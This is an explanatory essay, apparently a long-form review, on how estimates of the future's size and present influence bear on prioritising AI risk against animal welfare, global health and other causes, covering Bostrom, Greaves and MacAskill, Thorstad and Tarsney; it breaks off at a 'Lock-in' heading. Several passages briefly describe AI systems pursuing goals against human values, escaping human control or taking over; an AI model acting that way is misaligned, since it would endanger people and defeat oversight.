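# How the size of the future and the importance of the present affect the choice between AI risk, animal welfare and other causes

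## What is being compared, and how

Cause prioritisation means comparing broad problems to find where extra money or work would do the most good. Typical examples of these problems are malaria, factory farming and the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the people who make these comparisons belong to effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and professionals who try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can. Over the past decade, a large part of the movement has come to put AI risk first. The main reason is that the future could hold far more people and value than the present, and people alive this century may be able to steer it.

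Each problem on such a list is a cause area, meaning a broad problem that donors and workers can choose to address. The term is loosely defined. In *Why cause area as the unit of analysis*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recalls that Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished at least two meanings of it in 2014, and wonders whether people now use it as shorthand for the movement's established areas and a few others. The definition matters because a narrow problem tends to look more promising than a broad one. For example, "combating malaria" looks more promising than "global health" simply because malaria is one of the most promising problems within global health.

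People rank cause areas because a dollar given to one charity cannot go to another, and because most people have one career. A dollar also does much more good in some places than in others. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Britain's National Health Service and many US government agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found some that save a child's life for about $3,000. 80,000 Hours responds to readers who object to any ranking by arguing that people who refuse to compare problems still choose between them, but without much thought.

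### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The usual method scores a problem on three factors. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, devised it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that would disappear if people doubled the resources going into it. Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour the problem already attracts: the smaller the existing pot, the larger the proportional increase from one more dollar. In these units the intermediate terms cancel:

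good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Take two invented problems, and measure good in years of healthy life.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1 million years | 10 million years |
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 1% |
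| Scale (years per 1% solved) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra dollar) | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Product (years per extra dollar) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Doubling the effort on either problem gains 100,000 healthy years, but costs $10 million for A and $1 billion for B. So although B is ten times as large, each dollar spent on it gains a hundredth as many healthy years. The tractability figures are plausible. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggested that doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from an easy problem and 1% from a slow one.

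The bottom row is an average over the whole doubling. The first extra dollar should do more good than the last, since people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats a logarithmic curve as the most plausible shape for diminishing returns. On that curve, the first dollar does about 1.4 times as much good as the average one (one divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The correction is the same for A and B, so it doesn't change their order.

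In practice, 80,000 Hours converts each factor to a logarithmic score, in which two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. Problem A would lead B by four points, the gap at which the organisation starts to feel reasonably confident that one problem beats another. Some of its scores have implied 10,000-fold differences, which it does not believe, partly because a very high score may just reflect a mistake.

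*Against neglectedness* argues that the method works poorly where effort yields almost nothing until all the pieces come together at the end, as with a vaccine, which protects nobody while it is still in development. A more important difficulty for the choice between AI risk and animal welfare is that comparing scale requires a common measure. The rubric that 80,000 Hours published rates a 1% reduction in extinction risk the same as saving a billion healthy years of life every year, and turning 10,000 people vegan the same as saving 1,000 healthy years. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and says its choice of measures no longer fully reflects its thinking. The formula cannot supply these rates, so users have to decide for themselves how much a future person or a hen counts.

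"Good done" here means expected good. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, the same as a project certain to save 1,000. In the framework, a 10% chance of solving an entire problem therefore scores the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. Anyone who accepts this rule will sometimes prefer a long shot to a proven programme, and much of the case for prioritising AI risk depends on being willing to do so.

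### The contenders and who ranks them

80,000 Hours maintains a list of causes that gives a convenient overview of the field. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced it in January 2026 in this order: power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, a group of "emerging challenges", great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health, and climate change.

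80,000 Hours uses "AI risk" to include the danger that very capable systems might pursue goals at odds with human values and escape human control, or that a small group might use AI to seize power and keep it. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means trying to make such systems do what people intend and to contain them if they do not.

These dangers belong to a wider class called existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that people could survive an existential catastrophe, for example under a global totalitarian regime that never ends or a misaligned AI that keeps a few humans around much as humans keep pandas. Engineered pandemics are the main candidate outside AI. War between great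 powers matters partly because it could speed up the development of dangerous weapons.

Animal welfare divides into two causes, farmed animals and wild animals. According to 80,000 Hours, about a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, while philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming. Wild animals are far harder to count and to help. The case for trying is that many of them may suffer, and that someone may find safe ways to reduce that suffering.

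Global health is the established option, with stronger trial evidence and track records than any of the other causes. Around 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage.

Individual donors, foundations and academic philosophers all compare causes, and these groups overlap. Donors in the effective altruism movement choose between causes with their own money. Foundations do so on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It funds several causes, including AI safety, biosecurity and farm animals, and GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had also set aside $175 million in 2026 for the global health programmes GiveWell recommends. Academic philosophers supply much of the theory, and many of them did so through the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which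 closed in July 2025.

80,000 Hours is not a neutral source for comparing causes, and may never have been. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can). It has since stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI, so its ranking of factory farming above global health, for instance, rests mainly on past research.

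### The argument for putting AI first

The argument's central philosophical claim is strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our most important decisions is their effect on the very long-run future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define it by two conditions. In the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts, say, 100 years from now. Benefits are gains over wasting the money or time, judged by what people know when they decide. The decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career to choose.

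Greaves and MacAskill claim that the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small. Their near-term benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They acknowledge that campaigns against factory farming might do better than bednets, but they set animals aside to avoid comparing welfare across species, which is a sizeable omission for anyone choosing between AI risk and animal welfare.

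AI is part of the comparison because it is expected to be the turning point. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2016, 80,000 Hours looked for the next transition of that size and judged AI the most likely candidate.

Different writers defend different parts of the case for AI risk, and not all of them accept the whole. Assembled, it runs:

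1. The future is vast. In expectation it contains many times more lives than the present.
2. What people do now can affect that future lastingly.
3. Now is an unusually good time to do so.
4. AI is the main route by which people now can affect it.
5. Therefore reducing AI risk comes first.

The case needs all of the first four steps. If the future were small, its size would give AI safety no advantage over bednets or cage-free campaigns. If the future were vast but the effects of present actions faded within a few generations, its size would be no reason to act differently. If the effects lasted but a later century offered better opportunities, a donor might do more good by investing the money for someone to spend then. And if the present were the right time to act but AI were not the main route, the money might be better spent on pandemic prevention, or on something nobody has thought of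 yet.

The section "How large the stakes are said to be" covers the size of the future. "Whether what happens this century would last" tests the claim about lasting effects, and "Whether this is the most influential time" tests the claim about timing. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Hinge of history* connects the claim about timing to the choice of cause and to the choice between giving and investing. "How confident one can be about AI timelines and AI risk" tests the claim about AI.

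The remaining sections cover the step to the conclusion, which relies on some unstated assumptions. One is that preventing catastrophe is the best way to help the long-run future. A person might instead try to improve how the future goes if no catastrophe happens, and "Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect" examines that alternative. "Present-day animal welfare against AI risk in one calculation" covers the comparison that Greaves and MacAskill left out, and "Animals in the long-run future" considers whether a vast future might itself be a reason to work for animals. "Whether AI makes other work pointless" covers the worry that transformative AI would cancel the results of all other work. Finally, saying that a cause "comes first" could mean that it should get the largest share of resources or all of them, and "From expected value to a division of money and careers" discusses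 that question.

80,000 Hours describes how its list of causes would change without four contestable commitments: that AGI is likely to be hugely transformative and could arrive very soon, that existential and catastrophic risks deserve special weight because of their extreme scale, that all future generations matter and some present events could shape their lives, and that uncertain work can be worth doing for its expected value. For someone who rejects all four, it says, AI stands out less, while factory farming and global health rise. If that person also rejects moral concern for non-humans, global health might come top. But someone who cares about neither future generations nor animals, and who still expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030, could plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top because of the threat they pose to people already alive.

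## How large the stakes are said to be

The claim that the future is vast usually starts from an estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom sought a lower bound on how many people could live if an advanced civilisation settled the region of space around us. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If simulated people count as people, each star could support 10²⁵ of them at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

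Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, there would be 10²³ people, which puts the loss at over ten trillion lives per second. He cared little about the exact numbers so long as they were huge. He assumed that these lives would be worth living, because people generally think most present lives are.

### Why safety beats speed

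Bostrom concluded from this that raising the probability of survival matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years while people today could only hasten or delay settlement by years or decades. If a settled supercluster produced value at a steady rate for a billion years, one extra percentage point of survival probability would add 1% of that value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, slowing technology down by a decade would lose a hundred-millionth of the future's value, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the probability of survival by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

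Later writers often say "astronomical waste" when they mean extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping that phrase for the value lost through delay, and using "astronomical stakes" for the value lost by never expanding. According to the astronomical-stakes argument, the future is so large that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs most other good works. Bostrom's maxim that existential risk should be the sole priority goes further, and "Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect" examines it.

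In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the total amount of life the future could hold. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. With space settlement, he put the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most minds run on computers. Even on the smallest of these figures, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value of a hundred million lives.

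### From lives to dollars

Greaves and MacAskill used estimates like these in a comparison with bednets. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The expected number depends almost entirely on the large scenarios. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives.

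Because a skeptic might object that such remote possibilities drive the whole result, they used three much lower expected totals. The main estimate is 10²⁴, which a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Milky Way would supply by itself. The low estimate is 10¹⁸, and the restricted one, 10¹⁴, gives no weight at all to space settlement or digital minds. They then estimated the number of lives that $100 would save in expectation:

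| $100 spent on | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, only AI beats bednets, but the evidence for AI is also the weakest in the table. Asteroid estimates can draw on survey costs and impact frequencies, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give at the time, and assumed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. More pessimistic inputs reverse the result. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, $1 billion removes 0.001% of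 that risk, and the future holds 10¹⁴ people, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of inputs unreasonable, but concede that the issue is contentious.

All these figures come from one multiplication:

value = Δp × V

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of extinction, and V is the value of the future if humanity survives. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety work gives a Δp of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

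- With a modest V of 10 billion lives, about one century's worth of people, the work saves 100,000 lives. Bednets would save 250,000 for the same money.
- With V at 10²⁴ lives, it saves 10¹⁹.

The two options break even when V is 25 billion lives, or about two and a half centuries of people. So anyone who accepts this Δp can put AI safety ahead of bednets without believing in space settlement. An astronomical V leaves more room for error. At 10²⁴ lives, AI safety would still match bednets even if the estimate of Δp were forty trillion times too high. Small corrections to the probability therefore do little to weaken the argument. A critic has to show that V is much smaller, that Δp might be zero or negative, or that multiplying the two is the wrong way to decide. V could be smaller because humanity survives this danger but not a later one, as discussed in "Whether what happens this century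 would last".

### What the multiplication assumes

V also shrinks if later lives count for less than present ones. If lives count for 1% less with each year that passes, a steady population with 100 million births a year, continuing forever, is worth about 10 billion lives, which is the modest V above. Space settlement would add little, since a life 10,000 years away counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a present one. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate defeats theirs, and the arithmetic supports this unless the rate is tiny or falls over time. They defend their conclusion by saying that nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

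The multiplication also assumes that value keeps growing with the number of lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any one time, free and at peace. Many people would refuse to swap a guarantee of that world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Their refusal would make sense if value rose with total well-being but approached a ceiling. If that ceiling were near the value of such a utopia lasting a million years, V would be around 10¹⁵ lives, a billionth of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. That is still far more than AI safety needs on their Δp, but it leaves much less room for error. Bostrom replies to such views that not everything valuable has to keep growing with numbers, as long as some significant part of it does.

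Maximizing expected value also assumes neutrality about risk. Greaves and MacAskill argue that dropping this assumption strengthens their case, because a risk-averse person cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes, and extinction is among the worst. Refusing to act on tiny probabilities is a separate objection, discussed in "From expected value to a division of money and careers".

The most disputed assumption is that adding happy lives makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad because of how it affects people alive at the time. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss in the same broad range as those from world poverty and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important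 but would not outweigh every other cause, and a person's choice of cause would depend on where they could contribute most.

He added a complication that favours speed. Some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, perhaps including vastly longer lives. They would then have a reason to want the technology soon, since many of them will die while waiting for it to become safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

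(1 − risk of annihilation) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to a third. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in his models is usually a few years at most, though it grows when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as a shock to those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and calls its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal case for later work, so it doesn't retract the 2003 argument. It shows how much that argument relied on counting people who do not yet exist. If they count, a delay of ten million years is worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but if only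 existing people count, even ten years may be too long.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that person-affecting views can still support work on AI safety. An AI takeover, or a dictator who uses AI to hold power forever, might leave a huge population in place, including digital minds. AI safety would then make future lives better instead of adding to their number, and most views in population ethics count that as a gain. The argument also applies for people who expect the future to be bad overall and so would consider preventing extinction a mistake. But it only works if the AI-run future contains beings who can be well or badly off. If the AI kills everyone and its successors feel nothing, the only loss on person-affecting views is the shortened lives of people alive at the time.

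### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the lives a catastrophe would cut short are reason enough for governments to spend far more on prevention. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. These estimates imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

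They then estimate that a package of precautions, such as new vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point cut would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a 7% annual discount, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and they acknowledge that a full defence of it would take more detail. With the same inputs and a cost of $400 billion, the benefit would fall below the cost only if the cut were smaller than about 0.06 points.

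Most of the package goes to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. The AI spending alone would break even if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning to reach a much larger sum in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, then in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026).

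Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument demands more than voters in a democracy would accept. If the value of the future is astronomical, the argument implies that governments should tax people heavily to fund underground colonies, or pay researchers to stay away from technologies that carry even slight risks. They also think that ordinary cost-benefit policy would capture most of the available safety, because the best precautions already pass a cost-benefit test and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. In their example, two measures each halve the risk, starting from 1%, so the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Cost-benefit policy would mainly miss refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these save few people alive today. But if Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for such projects, that would justify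 spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

All this supports public spending on AI safety, but it doesn't show that a donor should put AI first. If Shulman and Thornley's package prevents five million deaths worldwide in expectation, it costs $80,000 per life, about twenty times as much as bednets. According to a calculation in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, reducing existential risk must cost less than $234 billion per percentage point to save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that AI risk is 0.1% and that $1 billion averts 1% of it, which implies a cost of $1 trillion per point, over four times too much. With Ord's risk estimate of 10% and the same assumption about spending, the cost is $10 billion per point, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The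 post itself concludes that AI safety probably isn't a strong priority without some concern for future people. That seems right for a donor who thinks the risk is around 0.1%, but a donor who accepts Ord's estimate could prefer AI safety to bednets for the sake of people already alive.

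## Whether what happens this century would last

Saving humanity from extinction this century secures a vast future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. The philosopher David Thorstad bases his main challenge to the astronomical-stakes argument on this condition. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less than they usually do. For the sake of argument, he accepts expected-value reasoning and counts future lives in full, so the dispute is about arithmetic and how dangerous later centuries will be.

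### If the danger never passes

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

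The whole future is worth only four centuries like the present one if existential risk is 20% per century, which is a little above Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. It is worth 999 such centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for all the later ones, which together come to *v* ÷ *r*. So

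gain = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on *r*. When *r* is high there is more risk to remove, but the future we can expect if we survive is shorter in the same proportion. For example, a 10% cut to a risk of 20% removes two percentage points when survival is worth five centuries, and a 10% cut to a risk of 2% removes a fifth of a point when survival is worth fifty. Both gain 0.1*v*, and even removing this century's risk altogether gains only *v*.

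The pessimist's case is weaker still if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, which might seem fairer because halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *v* ÷ *r*, which is 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

AI safety can still be a good use of money. If each century holds 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which saves an expected 500,000 lives, twice as many as bednets would. But bednets would now match AI safety if that estimate were too high by a factor of two, rather than forty trillion.

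Thorstad considers, among other possibilities, that the figure could be larger because later centuries might have more people or better lives. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is a constant 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation settling space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut is worth 60.5*v*. Growth adds far more value when the risk is low, and at 0.2% per century the cubic figure is about 75 million *v*. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic, since demographers expect the human population to shrink, and a species facing a 20% risk every century would have to start expanding soon.

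Present work might lower the risk in later centuries too, for instance by founding institutions that last. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries would gain 10*v*. If the risk were 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century, to 18%, would gain only five-ninths of *v*, while cutting it by 90%, to 2%, would gain 45*v*. Few people claim to know how to achieve any of these reductions.

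*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting three common errors in these calculations brings the value of reducing existential risk substantially below the leading estimates. According to a *Summary* of the paper, leading models leave out morally important parameters. One such parameter is the risk in later centuries. For humanity to last ten million centuries on average, the figure behind Bostrom's lowest total, the risk would have to be around one in ten million per century. If it stayed at 20%, surviving this century would bring an average of only five centuries, and so two million times fewer lives.

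### If the danger passes

Most people who think existential risk is high now expect it to fall to a very low level if we survive the current period, known as the time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase for the period after a species gains the power to destroy itself and before it learns restraint, which it may not survive.

Let the perils last *N* centuries at risk *r*, and let the risk then fall to a low level *l* for good. The value of cutting this century's risk by *f* becomes

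gain = *f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *l*) ÷ *l*

The first term is what humanity gains during the perils, and it never exceeds *f* × *v*. The second has three parts: the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of then getting through the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous ones, and the value of the safe future. If the perils end after this century, the whole formula shrinks to *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *l*. A 10% cut to a risk of 20% then has these values:

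| Risk per century after the perils (*l*) | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Under constant risk the same cut was worth 0.1*v*. Here it is worth 200*v*, 2,000 times as much, entirely because later risk is 2,000 times lower, at 0.01% instead of 20%. High present risk alone does not give the cut astronomical value. The period of high risk must also be short, because the chance of surviving it shrinks with every century it lasts. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and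 might as well enjoy the time left.

The bottom row of the table assumes a risk of 0.01% per century, which is about what Ord estimates for existential risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Reaching that level would mean eliminating almost every danger that people create. Even then, the future would last about 10,000 centuries on average and contain 10¹⁴ lives at today's population size, which matches Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ lives would require either a risk of one in a hundred trillion per century or a far larger population. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils followed by growth could well make existential risk reduction astronomically valuable.

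### Why risk might fall, and Thorstad's answers

People who think present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. By the same reasoning, we might expect the risk to rise as technology becomes more powerful, so anyone who expects it to fall by a factor of thousands needs to explain why.

One explanation is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals do not change much. Thorstad replies that neither Ord nor Sagan says much about why this would happen soon or how it would lower the risk so much. With greater unity, a government that now looks after 5% of the world's people might look after everyone. It would then have twenty times as many people to consider, so it should care up to twenty times as much about preventing extinction. Thorstad points out that this is orders of magnitude less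 than the pessimist needs. A twentyfold increase in concern could in principle reduce risk by much more than twentyfold, but no one has shown that it would. Voters might also reject a government patient enough to make large sacrifices for people thousands of years in the future.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument for a time of perils, which Thorstad ranks among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Consumption raises existential risk and safety work lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the best policy moves more and more workers into safety. Risk may climb for a few centuries, but it then falls towards zero if the benefit of extra consumption declines quickly enough and consumption does not create risk much faster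 than safety work removes it.

Thorstad's main objection is that the dangers behind most pessimistic estimates, rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology and not from consumption. Replacing consumption with technology would change the model substantially, because the safety sector also depends on technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends optimally, but countries have reason to leave the cost of global safety to each other, and people who worry about existential risk generally believe governments neglect the risk.

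Another proposal is to settle space, so that a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on others. This would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI system able to take over Earth, or that terrorists who could spread a pathogen to everyone on Earth would be unable to send it to Mars. Colonies several light years apart would have more warning, but people will not build those for millennia, and a time of perils that long would probably end in extinction first.

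The explanation that matters most for AI risk is that AI might make the world safe. Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it aside because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. This omission is a large gap for anyone using his work to choose between causes. If AI is both the biggest present danger and the most likely protection against later ones, a well-managed transition could end the perils within a century, and the 200*v* entry in the table would be closer to the truth than the 0.1*v* entry.

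Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis probably false. The 2023 paper concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. This difference is not crucial, because even an unlikely hypothesis can contribute most of the expected value. Someone who gives a 10% chance to perils that end this century and leave a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance to constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 20*v*. At a 1% chance the value is still 2.1*v*, more than twenty times what it is under constant risk. Thorstad's criticism therefore removes most of the value only for readers who find the hypothesis very improbable. For other readers, most of the value remains but depends on a scenario they may not believe in.

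### Effects that fade

Later events could also undo the effects of present actions even if humanity survives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks.

Some effects on the distant future are easy to predict. A person who shines a laser pointer at the sky can be fairly sure that, in a billion years, some photons will be crossing a region of space they would otherwise have missed. Effects that matter are much harder to predict. Expert political and economic forecasts are often poor, and they get worse as the time horizon gets longer. Human societies may also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences now lead to large ones later. There are few historical examples of anyone correctly predicting what their choices would do centuries afterwards.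 Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so the evidence about accuracy over thousands of years is indirect.

Tarsney tests the worry by comparing two ways to spend $1 million, which the Global Priorities Institute describes in its *Summary* of the paper. One is public health work in poorer countries, which yields an expected 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent a pandemic that would be an existential catastrophe. The difference the research makes lasts only until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, a later event that wipes out the difference between having acted and not having acted. Examples are a second catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway and the rise of another civilisation in our place, since the world would then contain a civilisation whether or not we had prevented the pandemic.

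If such events occur with probability *q* each year, the chance that the effect still exists after *t* years is about *e*^(−*qt*), and the effect lasts 1 ÷ *q* years on average. Tarsney uses two models of how much a surviving civilisation is worth. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so the total value of the effect is proportional to 1 ÷ *q*. In the other, humanity settles space in all directions and its resources grow with the cube of time. If settlement began at once, the total would be proportional to 1 ÷ *q*⁴, so halving *q* would multiply it by sixteen.

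In the model without growth, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that civilisation produces 10 billion years of healthy life each year. If $1 million raises the probability of survival by 1 in 100 million, which is Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI safety scaled down to that sum, it gains 100 expected years of healthy life per year and matches the public health work after a century. If $1 million buys only a millionth of that increase, the effect has to last a hundred million years to match it. A risk of 20% per century corresponds to a *q* of about 0.2% per year, so the effect lasts about 450 years on average, which is long enough in the first case but far too short in the second.

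Tarsney deliberately chose empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He found that the case for longtermism still looks robust for people who maximise expected value and do not mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, most of the expected value comes from those tiny probabilities. For example, someone might be 99% confident that *q* is 1 in 1,000 and give a 1% chance to 1 in a million. The unlikely possibility then supplies about 90% of the expected value without growth, and practically all of it with cubic growth. With cubic growth, it would still supply about half if its probability were one in a trillion.

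Fading influence does not refute the astronomical-stakes argument, but it can make the argument depend on a very small probability. People who think an effect has a reasonable chance of lasting millions of years have a fairly ordinary reason to work on it, but those who think this almost impossible would have to be willing to spend money on a tiny chance of success. "From expected value to a division of money and careers" discusses whether that is reasonable.

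### Lock-in

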